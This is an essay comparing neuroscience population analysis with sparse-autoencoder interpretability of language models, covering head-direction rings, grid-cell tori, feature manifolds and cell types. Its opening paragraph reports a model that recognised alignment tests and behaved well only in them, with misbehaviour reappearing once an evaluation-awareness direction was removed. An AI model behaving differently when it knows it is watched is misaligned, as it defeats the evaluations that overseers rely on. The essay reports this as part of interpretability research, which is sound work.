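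Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that its rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better at this than an ordinary steering direction. The birdsong experiments suggest caution, because the subtraction could have disturbed other parts of the computation, so the 8% need not be the model's rate in real use. Comparing the rise with the effect of random directions of the same strength would show how much of it comes from disturbance alone.

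The change of direction had critics. One commenter under the post objected that important scientific discoveries rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful, and another complained that interpretability had produced too little despite dominating the field for years. Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. The team partly conceded the first point and said some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research. Their own account supports a mixture, since exploration led to the discoveries they credit to SAEs and testing led to the decision to stop.

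Anthropic took another route in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders. An SAE's output still needs someone to interpret it, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. The new method removes the dictionary and describes the activity in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. One, V, turns a pattern of activity h into a description, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training reduces

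$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

Initial training on summaries of text enabled the copies to explain 30 to 40% of the variance. Training on the loss raised this to between 60 and 80%.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The early training and a penalty for drifting away from it are meant to keep the text intelligible. The descriptions usually get the theme right but often contain false details, such as naming a king who does not appear in a passage about his dynasty. The method therefore replaces a hard-to-interpret list of features with a readable account that may be partly invented, which is a danger for anyone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning.

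The team therefore checked the descriptions by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activity from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. In a test based on the hidden-goal exercise, AI agents that could read these descriptions found the cause of a model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing its training data.

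Anthropic did not drop SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the new method as a complement to existing techniques. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and described a version that works with averages over a whole turn of conversation.

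## Head-direction cells and days of the week: continuous variables split among many units

Head-direction cells have some of the tidiest tuning curves in the brain. Each cell fires most when the animal's head points in one particular direction, and less and less as the head turns away from it. Unlike the cosine curves of the motor cortex, these curves have held up, and few people doubt that the cells work as a compass. But direction is a circle, and a single cell can't represent it because, as in the motor cortex, the same firing rate fits two directions, one on each side of the cell's peak. The circle appears only in the activity of many cells together, and neuroscientists learned things from it that they could not learn from the separate curves. When a language model represents a continuous variable, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often produces a row of features that resemble head-direction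 cells, each covering a short stretch of the variable.

### A ring found without labels

As a mouse turns its head, its head-direction cells become active one after another. The population's activity follows a closed loop in activity space, returning to its starting point after 360°. The loop is a simple example of a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions on which activity patterns lie. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, explain that the tuning curves of all the cells jointly determine the loop's shape. Some of the cells in mice have tuning curves with several peaks, which bend the loop in odd ways, but it remains a loop. A cell that looks complicated on its own therefore need not make the population's code more complicated.

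In 2019 researchers recovered this ring from recordings of the mouse's anterodorsal thalamic nucleus without using any information about where the mice were facing. They kept every thalamic cell they had, whether it was tuned or not, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They counted each cell's spikes in bins of about a tenth of a second, so that each bin gave one point in activity space.
2. They drew a ball around every point and let the balls grow. As the balls merge, small gaps fill in quickly, but the hole in the middle of a ring stays open over a wide range of sizes.
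3. Having found one such hole, they fitted a closed curve through the points and marked off equal distances along it.
4. For each moment, they read off the position of the nearest point on the curve.

Once the researchers had chosen a zero point and a direction, these positions closely matched the measured angle of the head. Plotting each cell's firing against position on the ring recovered most of its tuning curve. In one session, position on the ring accounted for 94% of the shared variation between neurons, compared with 75% for the measured angle. The measured angle, which experimenters had been plotting the cells against, presumably accounted for less because a mouse's sense of direction is sometimes slightly wrong.

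The most informative result came from sleep, when researchers can't plot an ordinary tuning curve because the mouse's head is still. During REM sleep, the population's activity stayed on almost exactly the same ring and drifted around it, spending about equal time at every angle. The brain must therefore maintain the ring itself, since the mouse couldn't see the room. In non-REM sleep, the ring spread into a cone, with the overall firing rate as a second dimension. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also reports rings in waking and REM sleep, both in this nucleus and in the postsubiculum, a cortical area with many head-direction cells.

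Langdon and colleagues note that quite different circuits can produce the same ring, so finding the ring does not identify the wiring. Researchers have confirmed the mechanism cell by cell only in the fruit fly, whose compass neurons are physically arranged in a circle.

### The torus of the grid cells

Population analysis is even more useful for grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its location. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing but shifted relative to one another. If the animal moves one spacing along the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module can therefore represent location only within one repeating tile, and an animal that leaves the tile on one side enters it again on the opposite side. Joining the opposite sides of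 the tile gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in six modules from three rats. They used 65 to 149 cells per module, recorded while the rats explored an open box. In all six modules they found the set of holes that identifies a torus, and the holes persisted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Nearly every cell fired at a single place on the torus, although it fired at many places in the box. On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the cells' hexagonal patterns became distorted, but the torus remained and the cells kept their places on it. In most modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's position in space did. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during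 slow-wave sleep.

*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. This helps rule out the possibility that the shape came from the animal's path through a two-dimensional box. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic activity in the brain plays a key part in making the torus visible. Whether the torus appears therefore depends on more than each cell's map of the room, though this doesn't make the torus an artefact.

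Here, tuning analysis described the individual units accurately but left out how they together represent a continuous variable. Unlike in the motor cortex, it did not mislead anyone.

### Why a sparsity penalty cuts up a circle

Suppose a language model represents some circular variable in the simplest way, as a point on a circle of radius 1:

$$x = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

The model needs two dimensions for this, and nothing in them corresponds to a head-direction cell. An SAE trained on these points cannot use negative strengths, so one simple solution is to learn four directions, pointing right, up, left and down. The point at 30° is then 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". Every point on the circle is an exact weighted sum of at most two of these directions.

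The SAE could also learn twelve directions, 30° apart, and use only the one nearest each point. No point is more than 15° from a direction, so the error is never more than sin 15°, or about 0.26. Using the two nearest directions instead would remove the error.

| Dictionary | Active at once | Average squared error | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directions | up to 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
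| Twelve, nearest only | 1 | 0.023 | 0.99 |
| Twelve, nearest two | up to 2 | 0 | 1.02 |

Under the standard training loss, using only the nearest of the twelve directions gives a lower loss than using the four directions once the penalty's weight λ is above about 0.08. Using the nearest two of the twelve gives a lower loss than the four for any λ above zero. The advantage is greater still if the SAE may have only one active entry, because the four directions would then leave an error of up to 0.71.

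With n evenly spaced directions and exact reconstruction, the average total strength is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. More directions always help, but soon only a little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found the same when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries on a circle. The loss fell slightly as the SAEs covered the circle with more and narrower features. They warn that a large SAE might spend entries on ever finer slices of one circle instead of learning rare features.

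The neuroscientists started with tuned cells and found a ring, but in this example the ring is there from the start, and the SAE's sparsity penalty turns it into tuned units.

### Days, months and the width of a line

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate directions for breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible because its two coordinates are usually both active and they depend on each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0.

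To find such features, they grouped SAE entries whose directions closely aligned, rebuilt the model's activity from one group at a time, and looked at the shape it formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because it needs no special rule for the end of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is a turn of about 51°, so "two days after Saturday" is a turn of about 103° from Saturday, which lands on Monday. Experiments that changed the activity on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the idea that the models use them to answer such questions.

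The most detailed study of a curved variable is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break. To do so, it has to count characters, although its input tokens carry no information about their length.

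The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features from a relative of the SAE and plotted each feature's average strength against the number of characters so far. Ten features had smooth, hill-shaped tuning curves. One covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65, and the curves were wider for higher counts. Two features were active at most character counts. This is the same kind of code as in the twelve-direction example above, with the two nearest entries active.

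They then averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten features rebuilt the curve closely, with slight kinks. A probe could also read the count as a single number, with an R² of 0.985. Someone who saw only the probe result would have wrongly concluded that the model keeps the count on a straight line.

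Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse where a line break came next and hardly affected them elsewhere. In the second test, the researchers changed the count that the model had stored:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where a is the activity, μ₄₂ is the average activity at 42 characters and μ_c is the average at some other count c. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the swap only within the six dimensions.

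The curve also explains a step that the list of features obscures. Certain attention heads compare the current count i with the line width k. In a simplified version with both numbers on a circle, a head rotates one of them by a fixed angle and takes the dot product, which gives

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

Here ω is the angle per character and ε sets the rotation. The result peaks when ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line of text. If the values lay along a straight line instead, the same operation would multiply i by k, and the product has no peak. Several heads with different values of ε together give a precise estimate of the space left.

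Described using features, the same step is a table of interactions between every count feature and every width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of reading such a table a "complexity tax". But the features led them to the curve. They had first tried probing without features and made no progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly.

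Automatic labels would not have been enough. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, again found SAE features with hill-shaped tuning to position, but the features' automatic labels often missed their role in counting. The passages that most strongly activate a feature covering 35 to 55 characters share little except their position in the line, which few people would think to check.

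### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built a general theory of these cases. Most of the team worked at Goodfire, the interpretability company. They start from the usual premise that a model's activity is a sum of a few active features, but let each feature be a curved shape:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

S is the small set of shapes active on this input, m_i is a position on shape i, and f_i maps that position to a point in activity space. A sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987 might add a point on a temperature curve, a point on a circle of days and a point on a curve of years. If every shape is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the usual assumption behind SAEs. The general version is called an additive mixture of manifolds, and is treated as a working model rather than a claim about all networks.

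An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of entries rebuilds the whole shape. The group is no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a circle.
- **Shattering.** Each entry covers its own patch, and entries for different patches are rarely active together. The code that uses only the nearest of twelve directions does this.
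- **Dilution.** Several overlapping entries are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the shape. Many more entries take part than the shape has dimensions.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which entries cover the shape piece by piece.

They also proved a condition under which capture is guaranteed. Let k be the number of dimensions the shape spans, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. If k entries span exactly the right space, the reconstruction error is small, and

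$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

then those k entries are enough to rebuild the shape, with an error of about the same size. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so no two entries in the whole dictionary may be closer than about 70°. For a six-dimensional curve like the character count it is 1/11, or 0.09. Even 32,768 directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions would include pairs about that similar, and trained dictionaries usually contain much closer ones.

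The proof also assumes an ideal method for finding the strengths, one that allows negative values. An ordinary SAE cannot use negative strengths, so it needs at least three directions to cover a full circle centred on zero. Among any three directions in a plane, two have a similarity of at least 0.5, ignoring sign, which violates the theorem's condition. The theorem shows how much capture requires, but it gives little reason to expect capture in practice.

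To see what SAEs do when the right answer is known, the team made artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 shapes in all, and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each sample was the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active.

Capture was best with about four active entries. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared entries, and many more led to dilution. Even at the best setting, capture was probably incomplete, because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so rebuilding four of them exactly should take ten or eleven active entries. The result still shows that changing only the number of active entries can move an SAE from one regime to another.

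The team then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on nine variables, including temperature, age, colour, day and year. The reconstruction of each variable kept improving as they allowed more entries, even well beyond the number of dimensions the variable spans. They concluded that current SAEs dilute these shapes.

The plots of feature strength against year look much like tuning curves from neuroscience. Some features respond to particular decades, while others respond to the last digit and peak every ten years, as a grid cell fires at regular distances across a room. Someone who read the passages that most strongly activate one of these last-digit features would see 1947, 1967 and 1987, and might not realize that the feature helps to mark a position on a curve.

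### Putting the pieces back together

If the geometry is spread over many features, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s_a be 1 if feature a is active and −1 if it is not. In the Ising model, the logarithm of a pattern's probability is, apart from a constant,

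$$\sum_a h_a s_a + \sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\,s_a s_b .$$

The number h_a reflects how often feature a is active apart from the influence of other features. The coupling J_ab is positive if features a and b tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Couplings improve on plain correlation because if features A and C each tend to be active with B but have no direct connection, they will be correlated, but their coupling will be zero.

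Capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce mostly negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The size of a coupling therefore matters more than its sign for finding a group. For example, features for Monday and Thursday have a negative coupling because they are never active at once, and that is why they belong in the same group.

On the artificial data, the Ising couplings grouped the entries by the correct shape. In Llama, the team compared five measures of similarity on the top three features for each of colour, day and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active given that another is, separated the three variables most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them.

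This test is small and may be unfair to the older method, because Engels and colleagues did find their circles by grouping directions. In a circle of twelve directions, neighbours have a similarity of 0.87, so a method that links neighbours will join the whole circle. Keeping only three of the twelve, spaced 120° apart, removes the links between them.

The Ising method, run on a whole SAE without labels, found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is, but no one has yet tested whether the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because features with mixed selectivity blur the pattern of couplings. Grouping is hardest in the dilution regime, which they found in every SAE they kept for analysis.

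### Does curvature explain unstable features and brittle steering?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain several disappointing results with SAEs. One is that dictionaries trained on the same activity can contain different features. If many tilings of a shape are equally good, they say, each training run may produce a different one.

Two runs can learn different directions on the same circle, since turning all twelve by 10° leaves the loss unchanged. But the new features would be hard to tell from the old ones. However far the set is turned, every old direction has a new one within 15°, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. A fine tiling of a circle therefore can't explain features that have no counterpart in another run. Coarse tilings, higher-dimensional shapes and redundant entries allow larger differences between runs, so the explanation may work better there.

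Their direct evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different designs. The individual directions matched poorly, but on inputs from a single variable, the variable's geometry was closely matched across SAEs. This support is weaker than it seems because any SAE that reconstructs the activity well must preserve its geometry, as the paper notes, so the geometry would match whatever made the features differ. A better test would check whether features that tile a curve are less repeatable than features that don't.

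Two other results count against curvature as the main cause. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in nearly the same way. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, keeps the tiling fixed. A ring has no start, so its tiling may be less repeatable, which would be easy to check. Delisle and Tan made most of GPT-2's important features repeatable by adding a penalty to the SAE, without changing the geometry of GPT-2's activity.

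The argument about steering has a sounder basis. If the activity starts at 0° on the unit circle, we can try to steer it to 90° by adding the feature that points there. At strength 1, the activity turns only 45° and its length grows to 1.41. At strength 3, it turns 72°, but its length is more than three times normal. Increasing the strength brings the angle closer to 90° but moves the activity further from anything the model normally produces.

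Experiments on curved representations show the same kind of damage. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how a language model represents a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. They steered the model from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 by adding the difference between the average activities for the two. By the time the mean reached 500, the predicted distribution had become far too wide. When they followed the curve instead, the distribution kept its shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with adjustable curvature. Steering in a straight line broke down when the curvature was high, while a method that followed the surface remained stable.

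None of this tests SAE features directly. Both papers compare straight steering with curved steering, and Bhalla and colleagues steered between average activities for neighbouring values, not with SAE features. Curvature probably makes some features steer badly, but poor labels also explain part of the failure in the steering benchmarks, and many of the concepts people want to steer have no obvious position on a curve. To separate these explanations, someone could steer the same variable with one well-labelled feature, then with its whole group of features while keeping the activity on the curve.

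### Seven days or one ring

A circle in a plot also doesn't prove that the variable is continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examines the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. If the ring is continuous, points between Tuesday and Wednesday should have a meaning, such as late on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported evidence that they do. Mentioning an early hour moved a day's activity towards the day before, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the day after.

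Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activity about as much. Of the variation due to the hour, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring. When the researchers moved the activity along the ring in a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour hardly changed. Pushes of the same size outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours.

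When they also steered the model steadily around the ring from an early layer, its output stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at a late layer gave smoother changes, as Bhalla and colleagues had seen when they moved between days at a later layer. That smoothness may only reflect the model splitting its prediction between two answers. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters with little in between.

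The mouse's head-direction cells gave the opposite result on a very similar test. If the population's activity had been biased toward certain directions, it would have clustered around them during REM sleep, but it spread evenly around the ring. So a continuous angle and seven states arranged in a circle can look alike in a plot. A separate SAE feature for each day describes the seven states fairly well, but it leaves out the order of the days, which matters for calendar arithmetic.

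The character count is closer to the mouse's head-direction system, and a list of features leaves out much more there. The dictionary isn't wrong, since the ten features contain nearly all the information about the count and their tuning curves are accurate. But labelling the features one at a time repeats the limitation of tuning analysis, because the comparison between count and line width is simple only for the curve as a whole. Analysing features in groups partly corrects this, as population methods did for head direction. It doesn't show whether a group is a continuum or a set of separate states, so researchers who find a group should also check whether ordinary text produces activity in the gaps between its features, and whether the model's behaviour changes smoothly across those gaps.

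## Cell types and dictionary seeds: whether the chosen axes are real

A ring in activity space keeps its shape whichever units one uses to describe it, so neuroscientists who study population geometry could compare activity patterns without deciding whether any single cell was a meaningful unit. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't leave that question open, because the SAE produces a list of axes for someone to label. Neuroscientists still argue about whether cortical cells fall into natural types, and AI researchers similarly argue about whether a second SAE, trained on the same activity, finds the same features.

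### Rotating two neurons by 45°

Suppose neuron 1 fires at 20 spikes per second for red bars and not at all for green ones, while neuron 2 fires at 20 for vertical bars and not at all for horizontal ones. Now rotate the four activity patterns by 45°, and shift them so that no firing rate is negative:

$$r_1' = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2' = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{\sqrt2} + 14.1$$

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New neuron 1 | New neuron 2 |
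|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical | 20 | 20 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| Red horizontal | 20 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Green vertical | 0 | 20 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Green horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Neuron 1 was a pure colour cell. The new neuron 1 has mixed selectivity, averaging 21.2 spikes for red and 7.1 for green, and also 21.2 for vertical and 7.1 for horizontal. Yet the distance between the patterns for red vertical and red horizontal is still 20, and the distance between those for red vertical and green horizontal is still 28.3. A downstream cell that used to detect red when neuron 1 exceeded 10 spikes can now detect it when new neuron 1 fires more than new neuron 2.

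This works for any rotation R, any patterns x and y, and any set of readout weights w:

$$\lVert Rx - Ry\rVert = \lVert x-y\rVert, \qquad (Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x .$$

The rotated weights have the same length as before, so if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the readout is just as reliable.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that tuning curves determine the geometry of a representation. The reverse isn't true, because each curve is a projection of the whole arrangement of patterns onto one neuron's axis, and many sets of axes fit the same arrangement. If the noise is the same in all directions and for all stimuli, the geometry alone determines how well an ideal observer can tell any two groups of stimuli apart. Researchers can also use the geometry to compare a monkey's brain with a person's, or with an artificial network,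 even though their units don't correspond one to one.

The geometry doesn't show how the information is shared among the cells. A few selective neurons could carry a distinction, or many neurons could each carry a little of it. In an example that bears on the motor cortex, Kriegeskorte and Wei compare a population of cells whose bell-shaped tuning curves peak in sequence with a rotated version of that population. The two populations have different tuning curves but trace the same path through activity space.

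Something in the brain might depend on the axes, in which case ignoring them would be a mistake. Real firing rates can't be negative, so the rotated neurons needed a shift, and the new pair therefore fires 28.3 spikes per second on average, compared with 20 for the original pair. The original axes would suit a brain that saves energy. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, cite recent work arguing that alignment with the neurons' own axes may help computation, particularly when activity can't be negative and spikes use a lot of energy.

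### Do cortical neurons come in types?

One can plot each neuron as a point, with one axis for each variable it might respond to, instead of plotting stimuli in activity space. If neurons come in functional types, the points form clusters. Kaufman and colleagues call a population with clusters categorical and one without them category-free, and they regard these as two ends of a continuum.

Distinct cell types exist in some parts of the nervous system. The mouse retina has about 40 types of output cell, which differ in shape and gene expression as well as in what they respond to. Whether neurons in the frontal cortex fall into types is more contentious. In 2019, Hirokawa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that neurons in the rat frontal cortex fell into categories. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, these neurons tracked confidence and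 reward and fired only when the rats made decisions, and a 2021 study supported the finding.

But finding clusters doesn't support Barlow's view that each cell has one trigger feature. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study in which rats chose between two ports, using clicks and flashes that signalled the probability and size of the reward at each. Neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex formed clear clusters, but a decoder could read every task variable from every cluster. In the hippocampus, researchers can exclude all the place cells and still decode the animal's position from the remaining cells.

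Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, proved that in a class of recurrent network models, the number of functional cell types depends on the dimensionality of the population's activity. As the variance outside the first n principal components shrinks to zero, the number of types approaches n. They confirmed this in networks whose dimensionality they controlled during training, and report that recordings from across the mouse brain also support it. On this account, random mixing arises only when a population's activity is high-dimensional.

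The result comes from the rule that turns a neuron's input into a firing rate, and it does not hold for the inputs. A simple case suggests why. Suppose each neuron's input is a cosine of head direction that peaks at the neuron's preferred direction. All these cosines are weighted sums of the same two curves, so the inputs to a thousand neurons span only two dimensions. But a firing rate can't go below zero, so each neuron's tuning curve has a kink where it reaches zero. A weighted sum of other curves can reproduce that kink only if one of them has a kink in the same place. Each new preferred direction therefore generally adds a dimension, and the rates can span just a few dimensions only if many neurons share the same curve.

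If this applies to real brains, analysts who treated all rotations as equivalent left out something that can be predicted from the geometry. Low-dimensional activity in a population of neurons would then be a sign that the neurons come in types.

### A survey of the mouse cortex

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence against types. Earlier studies had conflicting results that were hard to compare because they used different animals, brain areas and tasks. This study used public recordings of about 14,000 neurons in 43 areas of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task, in which mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. In some blocks of trials, the image appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right.

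For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward, and whisker movements. This made each neuron a point in an eight-dimensional space. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons of each area into groups, and measured how close neurons were to others in their own group compared with those outside it.

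A clustering algorithm will divide any data into groups, even a single cloud of points. For example, splitting a bell-shaped distribution at its middle produces two groups that account for 64% of its variance. The researchers therefore compared each area with artificial neurons drawn from a single cloud with the same average and correlations between variables. One prefrontal area seemed to contain a group of neurons for whisking and another for a combination of image side and choice, but its clustering score was no better than that of the artificial neurons.

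They tested only areas with at least 50 neurons that responded clearly to the task. Three had significant clusters: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Even these clusters usually reflected mixtures of sensory, motor and cognitive variables. Clustering became weaker and the dimensionality of the activity rose from the primary sensory areas towards the areas involved in cognition. This agrees with Langdon and Engel's result. It also follows from counting. If an area's neurons formed k perfect clusters, each cluster would act as one large neuron, so the activity could span at most k dimensions.

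When the researchers pooled neurons from areas that had no significant clusters on their own, they found clustering in two of the four groups of areas they could test, and in the cortex as a whole. In the Columbia University Zuckerman Institute press release *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to voting maps, where whole regions may lean one way but a closer look shows a mixture of opinions.

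The study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, as Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) reported. Fusi, one of its senior authors, said of specialised neurons, "We're saying they are the exceptions. They're not the rule."

That seems right for this task, but the negative results are weaker than the positive ones. The model behind the eight numbers explained only 16% of the variance in a typical neuron's activity. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests for clusters quickly lose power as the number of variables grows, and 50 neurons are not many in eight dimensions. The method did detect clusters in the pooled populations, but those were also larger. The decline in clustering across areas is harder to dismiss, and the researchers also found it when they used average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of the eight numbers.

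A different task might also reveal different types. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, realistic situation. Types might also depend on what neurons compute rather than which variables they follow. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes clusters of prefrontal neurons that can perform the same computation in different tasks, on information as different as sensory input and plans for action.

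### How far tuning analysis has declined

Neuroscientists still measure tuning. *The ferret higher visual cortex encodes different features of naturalistic motion* (Boubenec, December 2026) combines single-neuron tuning with population decoding. Ferrets' neurons became selective for a moving pattern's orientation and coarseness within 190 milliseconds, and for its direction later. In a 2026 study described in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, face cells in macaques first responded to any object, then rapidly switched to faces alone. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response would have blurred the two stages together.

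Neuroscientists still measure tuning curves, but they are less inclined to treat one as a full account of a cell's function. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider tuning curves a useful first description of how single neurons encode a variable, but warn against treating the curve as the mechanism. Posani and colleagues began by measuring the selectivity of every neuron, then examined how those measurements were distributed. The Transmitter quotes Fusi's advice to colleagues, "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

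### How an SAE chooses its axes

A geometric analysis treats rotated sets of axes as equivalent, but an SAE's sparsity penalty distinguishes between them. Suppose a model represents two properties as perpendicular directions of length one, and inputs usually have exactly one of the two properties. If the dictionary entries lie along those directions, an input with one property needs one entry at a strength of 1. If the entries are rotated by 45°, the same input needs two of them at 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, so training will favor the first dictionary.

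This gives us more reason to think that SAE features are meaningful than we would have for the axes of an arbitrary rotation. But how strongly training favors one set of axes over another depends on the difference in their loss and on how many entries the SAE has. If two sets give nearly the same loss, which one training finds can depend on the random initialization.

A larger dictionary can replace one feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, had one feature for base64 strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three instead, for letters, digits and encoded text. To see why, suppose there are only two kinds of string, which the model represents at (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). A single entry pointing along (1, 0) misses 0.09 of a total squared activity of 1.09, or about 8%. Two entries, one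 for each kind, miss nothing, and only one is active at a time. The second entry may fit only in a larger dictionary.

Splitting also changes which inputs look alike. In the model's activity, the two kinds of base64 string are 0.6 apart, while each is about 1.48 from an unrelated concept represented by a perpendicular vector of the same length. In the list of feature strengths after the split, all three are 1.48 apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same effect in neurons with narrow tuning, which they call a "splitter" code. The population's responses to lines 30° apart can differ as much as its responses to lines 90° apart. Someone who compared inputs by their active features could conclude that the model represents the two kinds of base64 as unrelated.

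In feature absorption, the broad feature survives but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short" because the feature for that word includes the same direction. The sparsity penalty leads to this for the same reason that it leads to features for combinations. A researcher who removes the "starts with S" feature to test whether the model relies on first letters won't remove that information when the word is "short". If the model still answers correctly, the researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't use first letters.

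In 2025, Leask and colleagues showed that SAE features vary with the size of the dictionary and that features from different dictionaries can be merged, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Leask and colleagues argued from this that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning that good dictionaries do not converge on a single correct list. Also in 2025, Paulo and Belrose kept the model, the data and the dictionary size fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. The SAEs still learned substantially different features.

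### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues, at the Russian company T-Tech, studied which features change between runs and whether those features matter. They trained 96 SAEs on the activity of one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at once. They trained all 96 on the same data in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

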